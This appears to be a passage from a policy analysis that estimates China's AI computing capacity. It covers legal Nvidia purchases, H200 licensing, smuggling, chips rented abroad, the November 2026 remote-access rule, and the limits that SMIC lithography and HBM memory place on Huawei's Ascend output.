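| Chip | When China could buy it freely | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
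| Nvidia H20 | October 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | October 2023 to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

Most of these counts come from Epoch AI's data, and ChinaTalk gives the total a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of that uncertainty comes from the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and an analyst has to guess China's share. The A800, H800 and H20 were designed only for China. ChinaTalk leaves out Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, which rarely leave those companies' clouds, and Intel's Gaudi, for which it found no confirmed Chinese buyer.

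Each rule changed which chip China bought. Nvidia could sell the H800 for only a year, while the rules still exempted chips with slow links. The H800 makes up 6 percent of the chips in the table but a quarter of the computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The H20, which followed, makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100e, so it added less than twice as much capacity as the H800.

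Legal purchases also rose after each tightening, from about 30,000 H100e a year before October 2022 to 155,000 in the following year and roughly 165,000 a year in the H20 period. This increase doesn't show that the rules failed, because demand for AI chips was much lower in 2020 than in 2024, and without the rules Chinese companies would surely have bought faster chips with the same money.

ChinaTalk is more confident in this total than in any of its others, but the range is probably too narrow. CSIS counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times ChinaTalk's 237,500. At ChinaTalk's mix of the two models, the CSIS count would equal about 514,000 H100e instead of 155,000, raising the legal total above 800,000. Nvidia reports revenue, not units, so anyone counting its chips has to assume prices. A gap this large suggests that these assumptions add more uncertainty than the range reflects.

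The figure in the MI308X row looks too high, though it hardly affects the total. It implies 0.66 H100e per chip, or a TPP of more than 10,000, but exporting a chip with a TPP above 4,800 to China required a licence. At that limit, 32,500 chips would provide less than 10,000 H100e.

### The H200: Washington's permission and Beijing's limits

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect the following January with its rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, which the 2023 limits did not consider, is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both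 conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 2.5 H100e, does not qualify because its TPP is nearly 40,000.

The rule also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up foundry capacity that American users need. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before they are exported. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and the applicant must give the U.S. government a list of such users from China, Russia and several other countries.

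Only exports from the United States qualify. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this arrangement and puts the number of approved Chinese buyers at ten, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). The total of up to a million chips would provide more than twice the computing power, measured in H100e, of all China's earlier legal purchases.

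Few of these chips reached the mainland, because the Chinese government held them back. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, cites two people who said in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing had let in small batches, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. The story also cites a July report by The Information that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The officials wanted companies to use these for training and to prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

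No source gives a count of the H200s delivered, but Nvidia's revenue figures allow a rough upper limit. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reports, citing Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department, that deliveries had begun by mid-July 2026 in very limited numbers. Nvidia told investors in August that H200 sales to China had made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, or less than $890 million. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and systems from the H200's generation, Hopper, to China. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief and at the time its interim head, then said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason.

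To turn dollars into chips takes a price. Prior (2026), in *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong*, gives $27,000 for an H200, which leads to:

($0.89 billion + $2.4 billion) ÷ $27,000 ≈ 122,000 chips at most

The price may be unreliable, because Prior multiplies it by 2 million chips and gets $5.4 billion, a tenth of the correct total. At $20,000 a chip, the ceiling would be about 165,000 chips. Either way, Nvidia had sold China roughly 100,000 H200s by December 2026. The number running in mainland data centres is probably lower, in the tens of thousands, if "several" companies received 10,000 each and the other buyers got little. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for that quarter.

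The stockpile in Hong Kong doesn't fit these accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would have cost about $16 billion, five times the licensed sales Nvidia had reported. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, in which case the sales haven't been recorded yet. Non-Chinese middlemen may have bought them, so the revenue appears under another country. Or the two people who spoke to Reuters may have the number wrong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the number is right, the American volume condition means that customers in the United States have received at least 1.2 million H200s.

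For most of 2026, then, Beijing restricted legal imports of H200s more tightly than Washington did, so American export controls don't explain all of the shortfall. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Prior, thinks China's restraint shows that it doesn't consider a short-term advantage decisive and is confident of replacing American chips in the medium term. The reported preference for using H200s in training suggests that Beijing also wants to guarantee customers for Chinese processors. Because those processors are most competitive at running models, Beijing would keep foreign chips out of that market first while still letting in some for work that domestic chips do badly.

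Chinese companies wanted more chips than they got. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that these three companies ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a less powerful graphics card that Nvidia can export within the limits. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* implies about 60,000 cards at the same price. A card under the TPP limit of 4,800 is worth at most 0.3 H100e, so even the highest of these numbers would add no more than about 90,000 H100e. Nvidia's supply, rather than either government's rules, is the bottleneck here.

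### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk starts its count of smuggled chips in 2024. Before the rules of October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones, so they had little reason to pay a smuggler. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, with a median of 140,000 chips and a 90 percent range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumes that nearly all of these were H100s and H200s and counts each as one H100e.

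For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation similar to the one CNAS had used. The modeller gives each uncertain quantity a probability distribution instead of a single value. The computer then draws one value for each quantity and calculates the result, repeating this 200,000 times in ChinaTalk's case. The spread of results becomes the estimate. ChinaTalk's median was 312,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 176,000 to 565,000.

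Smugglers probably brought more computing capacity into China in 2025 than in 2024. The B200 was now widely available, and each one provided about two and a half times as much computing power as earlier smuggled chips. American officials cut off the H20 in April, which left Chinese companies short of chips for running models. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in a single quarter, and that the B200 was the most popular.

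But a simulation's results are only as good as the distributions chosen for it. ChinaTalk's median was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound for smuggling, which increased the median by 30 percent. By a rough calculation, at $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, $2.6 billion would buy 52,000 chips, or 130,000 H100e, more than half of the old median. The estimate would probably change again if investigators found another plot of that size. The range for 2025 is much narrower than the one for 2024, but nothing suggests that smuggling became easier to observe.

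ChinaTalk's range for both years together, 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, is the sum of the two lower ends and the sum of the two upper ends. This wide range is safer to use because the two estimates rely on similar methods, and a modeller who misjudges how much smuggling escapes notice in one year will probably misjudge it in the next. If the errors were unrelated, the range would be too wide, since both years would seldom be at an extreme at once.

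By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is roughly $900,000 per server, or more than $100,000 per chip, compared with a legal price of about $27,000 per chip. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. The tripling of the H200 server price, even as the chips aged, suggests that smuggled and permitted chips together fell far short of demand. The high prices gave anyone who could bring in more chips a strong reason to do so, but they don't indicate how many got in.

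*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published at the end of 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, makes a much larger claim. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That figure has to be converted from power to chips to compare it with the other estimates. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at about 10.2 kilowatts and an eight-chip B200 server at about 14.3. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s, or 840,000 B200s, equivalent to 2.1 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling, these numbers would be perhaps a quarter lower. Even so, the claim is two to five times ChinaTalk's median, although it covers most of an extra year.

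Nanos and colleagues say that for years more chips have left the factories than they can find in data centres outside China. Their full calculation rests on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, but they also make a public argument from trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China.

Nanos and colleagues themselves give an innocent explanation for much of that mismatch. China records the country where a good was made, while Taiwan records the country it shipped the good to. When a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan therefore records an export to Malaysia, and China records an import from Taiwan. That route isn't illegal in itself, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which the controls don't cover. The ratio of 75 is also large partly because Taiwan ships so few servers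 directly to China. It is therefore a poor measure of the volume of trade, and it doesn't show how many of the servers contain AI chips.

The unit prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the average rose sharply in 2026, to above that of servers shipped to the United States. An ordinary server costs a small fraction of that, and so would a server with the cards that Nvidia can export legally, since eight RTX PRO 5500s cost less than $100,000. The most likely explanation is that the shipments included restricted AI servers. However, shippers may declare a whole rack as one unit, and forty ordinary servers at $10,000 each would then have the same declared value as one AI server. That could explain some of the entries, but it's hard to see why shippers on these routes would suddenly have changed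 how they declare servers in 2026.

Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is about 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, drawing roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The public statistics would therefore account for about a quarter of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts. ChinaTalk's medians for 2024 and 2025, converted in the same way, add another 0.4 gigawatts. The combined total is a little over half of the SemiAnalysis figure, or somewhat more if that figure includes cooling. The rest would have to come from routes that leave less trace in Asian trade data. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

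The claim is therefore plausible but not established. It falls within the range of the older estimates, whose upper ends for 2024 and 2025 alone would total about 1.4 gigawatts. The $11 billion figure is the firmest new evidence, and it suggests that smuggling in 2026 exceeded ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025.

A smuggled chip may also deliver less computing than a legal one because Nvidia doesn't repair it, and it isn't clear how well other engineers can. A large training run may use thousands of chips for weeks and stops when some of them fail, so poor maintenance matters more for large training runs than for running models on a few servers at a time.

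### Capacity rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a B200 can rent one in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the capacity rented this way is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1,800,000. Renting is the largest source in its estimates, ahead of domestic production, and makes up more than a third of all the capacity it attributes to China. The share is so large partly because the data centres in Southeast Asia contain Nvidia's newest chips, each with the computing power of many H20s.

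The estimate comes from a second Monte Carlo simulation. ChinaTalk began with clusters built specifically for Chinese companies and gave each a range of possible sizes. The largest source of variation is a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Other clusters include projects for Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A few sites, such as those of the company INF Tech, have narrower ranges because their chip counts are confirmed. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports. Finally, it multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered access.

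That last factor is the weakest part of the method, because evidence about known clusters can't show how many unknown ones exist. Rentals are harder to trace than smuggled chips, which have to cross a border, or chip factories, which have customers and suppliers who talk. Rental contracts are private, and the same machine can serve a Chinese customer one month and a Brazilian one the next. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. It considers the "neoclouds", smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, the least understood part of the market. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Such records would narrow the estimate more than further modelling.

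ChinaTalk calls rented capacity "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of its range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling. The range should probably be wider, particularly at the top, to account for undiscovered contracts. The median suggests that rented capacity is of the same order as China's domestic production, which ChinaTalk puts at about 900,000 H100e, but the estimate is too uncertain to show which is larger.

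The usefulness of the rented chips is also disputed. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use them for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. One reader replied that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle, and the reader's position on latency is stronger. Chips constantly exchange data during training, but they can do so inside a single building. Only the training data and the finished model have to cross the border, and a delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference to either. Delay matters more when a model answers users, but even then a chatbot can tolerate it. If this is right, a large rented cluster is more useful for training a leading model than the same number of H100e spread across hundreds of small Chinese centres.

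### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, American law restricted chips mostly according to where they were and who owned them. The January rule on the H200 kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies outside China, so ByteDance couldn't easily ship restricted chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a non-Chinese operator. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on physical shipments.

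Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, sets out how it works. The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means a total TPP of more than 12 million:

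12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100e

About 300 B200s reach that level, so the rule allows enough computing for a small business or a university group but not for training a leading model. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, because the rule combines the capacity of data centres that share resources and balance work between them. Operators would need about 1,350 unconnected sites to keep ChinaTalk's million H100e below the limit.

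An operator that changes the chips' use after they arrive, for instance by taking on a large Chinese customer, also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule still covers chips that are put into a foreign-made product. Data centres that already provided significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts "commercial recommender" uses, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products a person sees. Depending on its scope, this exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main business relies on such a system.

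The same rule also aims to prevent smuggling. It requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them, but exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters. Malaysia and Indonesia are the two countries with the suspicious server prices in the trade statistics.

The rule has at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues, writing two weeks after it took effect, point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The new requirement applies only to exports and to transfers between foreign parties, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

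The new rule's first effects are on new capacity. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in those countries that servers they had ordered won't arrive. Some data centres that had signed up Chinese companies are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for such projects. All of this is second-hand and only a few weeks old. Part of it may also be a reaction to Washington's growing scrutiny of smuggling, and companies often stop shipments while their lawyers read a new rule and resume them later.

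The stock of rented chips has probably changed little so far, since operators can keep serving Chinese customers without a licence until February. If the government then refuses most licences and can make operators comply, the controls will, for the first time, remove a large amount of capacity that China already had, whereas earlier rules only slowed additions. Some of the demand would then move to the other channels. Chinese companies would press Beijing harder to release the H200s in Hong Kong, and smugglers could charge even more.

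### Whether rented capacity belongs to China

Unlike Chinese statistics, ChinaTalk's total for China includes rented chips, a choice that changes the total by more than half. Rented chips must be counted when estimating what Chinese laboratories can build this year, because a company that trains a model in Johor can copy it to Beijing and keep it after the contract ends. For consistency, an analyst who credits American companies with their data centres in Malaysia should also credit ByteDance with the chips it rents there.

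The main counterargument is that China does not control the chips it rents. The November rule gave operators three months to get permission or stop, and no foreign government could impose that on chips inside China. In a serious conflict, China would have to assume that it would lose its rented capacity within days. Some users could not rely on that capacity even in peacetime. The Chinese military is unlikely to run secret work on machines that an American company can inspect, and companies with sensitive data on Chinese users face legal limits on sending it abroad.

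A total for China should therefore list rented capacity on a separate line. Leaving it out would make the controls look more effective than they were up to November 2026, because Chinese customers were using some of the chips abroad that the controls kept out of China. But adding it to the chips inside China without comment would hide how much of the total depends on American permission. The date also matters, because a cluster counted as Chinese capacity in 2025 may be serving someone else by the spring of 2027, even though its hardware has neither moved nor failed.

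## What limits China's own chip production

Chips from Chinese factories are the part of China's supply that a foreign government would find hardest to cut off. The export controls affect them indirectly, by restricting chipmaking tools and memory. How much capacity a restriction costs China depends on where it enters this calculation:

good logic dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

finished chips = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × the share of packages that work

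capacity added = finished chips × H100e per chip

Controls on lithography reduce the number of wafers, the yield, and each chip's performance. Controls on memory reduce the number of memory stacks. The scarcer of the two inputs, chips or memory, limits total output, so tightening controls on the other makes no difference until that shortage eases.

### Printing circuits without EUV

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Chinese chipmakers use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres, and their best machines are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and only ASML sells them. In 2018 the US government began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales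 to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

An immersion scanner can print parallel lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres in one exposure. In double patterning, a plant prints these lines, coats their sides with a thin film and strips the original lines away. This leaves two thin walls for each line, which halves the spacing to about 40 nanometres. Quadruple patterning repeats the process on the new walls and can reduce the spacing to about 20 nanometres.

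In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made on N+3, its most advanced process. The finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, which is too fine for double patterning, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for that layer. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, are at the limit of double patterning. An EUV machine can print lines about 32 nanometres apart in a single exposure.

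Each extra round of patterning adds deposition and etching steps at SMIC, and the plant needs more masks to cut the lines into separate wires. Every mask has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and a misaligned mask can ruin the circuit. For this reason, Rajesh Krishnamurthy of the teardown firm TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" on SMIC's N+3 process, Tom's Hardware reports. Each wafer also passes through the scanners more often, so a plant with a fixed number of scanners finishes fewer wafers.

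Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's N+3 process with N6, an older process that TSMC developed with unrestricted access to Western tools. They measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and 107.7 million on N6. But TSMC needed at most double patterning for the wiring layers they examined. The controls made this density harder and more expensive for SMIC to reach, but didn't prevent it.

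Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which Epoch AI puts at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice the density of N+3. A designer using N+3 therefore needs roughly twice the silicon to do the same arithmetic. N+3 is also less power-efficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's low-power phone cores did 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core did on 4.5 watts, although some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design.

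Epoch AI thinks SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimeter with its next process, N+4, and 164 million with N+5. N+4 would only match TSMC's N5, which Huawei was using in 2020, and would require quadruple patterning on more layers. TSMC plans to start its much denser A16 process by 2028, so Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead in density.

Production on SMIC's lines is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. At a steady production rate, this delays output without reducing it. But because SMIC is expanding, chips that TSMC would deliver this year arrive next year. Slow production also means engineers wait longer to learn whether a fix has worked.

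### China's own scanners and the allied controls

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine using parts from older ASML machines (via StratNews Global). The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic (via TechSpot). The machine had not produced any chips by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

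In October a Chinese start-up demonstrated a separate EUV light source that produces 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes it as years from viability. ASML's production machines use sources of at least 250 watts, so each exposure at 15 watts would take at least sixteen times as long. EUV is therefore unlikely to add much to China's computing capacity before 2030, even if the prototype works on schedule.

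Domestic DUV machines are closer to use. The first Chinese immersion scanners went into limited production in mid-2026, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. But James puts output at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. The leading model also uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, according to a Financial Times investigation that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. If Zeiss or the German government cut off the supply of lenses, making even five machines a year might be difficult.

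For now, SMIC depends on scanners from ASML, many of which remain legal to sell. The Netherlands restricted some DUV models in 2023. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, point out that ASML could still ship its NXT:1980 machines to China, including to some SMIC plants, even though those machines can print 7-nanometre-class chips. They add that when Washington announces a new tool control, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match it, or never do, and Chinese firms use the gap to order years' worth of equipment.

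The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to close this gap. When it was introduced in April 2026, it would have banned the sale of immersion scanners and cryogenic etching tools anywhere in China, according to a summary from Senate Democrats. Lawmakers later dropped the blanket ban on the etching tools, Tom's Hardware reports. On 8 December both chambers put the bill into their drafts of the annual defence act (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). The Dutch trade minister was in Washington that week to lobby against it. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls before Washington applied its own rules to their companies. The rules would expire after five years, and foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt.

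The bill's licence requirement for servicing machines in Chinese plants could affect production sooner than its other provisions. Scanners gradually lose output without spare parts and recalibration, whereas a ban on new scanners only slows expansion. The bill would also affect memory production, because DRAM makers use immersion scanners.

### Yield, and why Huawei shrank its dies

The cost of an immature process rises steeply with the size of the die. If fatal defects land at random on a wafer, the expected number on a die is its area A multiplied by the defect density D, and the probability that a die has none is:

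Y = exp(−A·D)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70 percent, which implies a defect density of D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². The table shows the estimated yield for both die sizes at this defect density and at a lower one.

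| | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies on a 300 mm wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 51 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Yield at 0.10 defects per cm² | 51% | 67% |
| Good dies per wafer | 41 | 96 |

At the higher defect density, reducing the die area by 40 percent doubles the yield and more than triples the number of good dies per wafer. Huawei accepted lower performance per chip in exchange. Its CloudMatrix 384 system delivers roughly 300 PFLOPS from 384 chips, according to Tom's Hardware, which makes each 910C equivalent to about 0.79 H100e. The newer 950 provides a third less, at 0.51 H100e, but a wafer of 950s would supply about 13 H100e, compared with fewer than 6 from a wafer of 910Cs.

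On the process with fewer defects, the smaller die would raise output per wafer by only about 50%, so a company with access to TSMC has much less reason to shrink its dies. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, and Epoch AI thinks the change of supplier is the likely reason for the redesign. The percentages are only illustrative, because the formula counts a faulty die as a total loss, while chipmakers can switch off the faulty sections and sell the rest.

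Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, but N+4 is expected to be only about 20 percent denser than N+3. Unless Huawei finds large gains in design or clock speed, it will need 4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much logic silicon in each package, or nearly seven dies of the present size. Such a chip would compare far better with Nvidia's, but each one would take more than three times as much wafer area, so computing capacity per wafer would rise by only about 20 percent.

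After that, Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. If a factory bonds whole wafers together before sorting out the bad dies, a stack works only if both of its dies work, so its yield is the product of the two layers' yields. In Epoch AI's illustration, about half the stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. The export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools, which probably made the approach more attractive.

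### The memory shortage

Memory is harder for China to replace than logic. To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer etches holes through finished DRAM dies, fills them with metal, grinds the dies thin and bonds eight or more into a stack. One bad layer can spoil the stack. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that CXMT's yield on HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, is only 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, these yields would imply success rates of about 84 and 96 percent per layer. CXMT's process could therefore be only moderately worse at each layer and still need nearly three times as much material for each good stack.

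Chinese companies prepared for the American memory controls by stockpiling. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign memory stacks that the companies obtained, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung sold 7 million in the month between the day the rule was announced in December 2024 and the day it took full effect. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so at a packaging yield of 80 percent, those 7 million would be enough for 700,000 chips, nearly as many Ascends as Huawei made in 2025.

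Epoch AI estimates how much was left by the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that Huawei received 80 percent of them and that 80 percent of packages work:

Huawei's share: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB

used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

chips the rest can supply: 45 million GB ÷ 128 GB × 0.8 ≈ 280,000

The two chip counts in the second line are for the older 910B and the 910C. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it believes smuggled memory met some of the demand in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile unused. This addition is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from sudden rises in revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues allege that the distributors shipped the memory attached to chips that didn't work,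 which would have avoided a rule that covers only separate memory stacks. With or without the smuggled memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly, but from almost nothing. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, put the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. China's requests in trade talks also suggest a shortage of HBM. Patel and colleagues report that in 2025 Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

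Huawei worked around the shortage by building a chip without HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the type found in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is half that of the 910C and less than half that of an H100. Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage of processing the prompt, where slow memory matters least. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM and is better suited to generating answers and to training.

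| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM | 128 GB, probably similar to LPDDR | 96 or 144 GB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| H100e per chip | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | 430,000 | 750,000 | 320,000 |
| Source of the memory | Stockpile, with help from smuggling | CXMT | CXMT and the smaller firm XMC; smuggling for 80,000 chips |
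| Total H100e | 340,000 | 379,000 | 162,000 |

The bottom row adds up to Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e for 2026. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips have Chinese HBM, and they provide about 121,000 H100e, or 14 percent of the capacity.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei couldn't make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. They now seem to have underestimated the number of chips, because they didn't expect Huawei to design half its output around the HBM shortage. Their estimate of the shortage looks more accurate. They expected CXMT to make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's current estimate for all Chinese suppliers.

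### Epoch AI's model of Huawei and Nvidia

Epoch AI projects Huawei's and Nvidia's output from their memory supply. For Huawei, it starts with the wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM, takes Huawei's share and adds the output of XMC, which it assumes is a tenth of CXMT's. It then converts the wafers to working stacks, the stacks to chips and the chips to H100e. The wafer figures are for the end of each year, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Accounting for both timings cuts its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. For Nvidia, it starts with the company's share of the world's HBM.

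| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers a month for HBM, end of year | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |
| Nvidia's lead in usable memory | 73 times | – | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | – | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in output | about 200 times | – | about 100 times |

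The last row is the product of the two above it. It counts only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, which amount to about half a percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, so Nvidia's lead is 200 times. Counting all of Huawei's chips, which amount to just under 4 percent, the lead is 26 times. By 2028 Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

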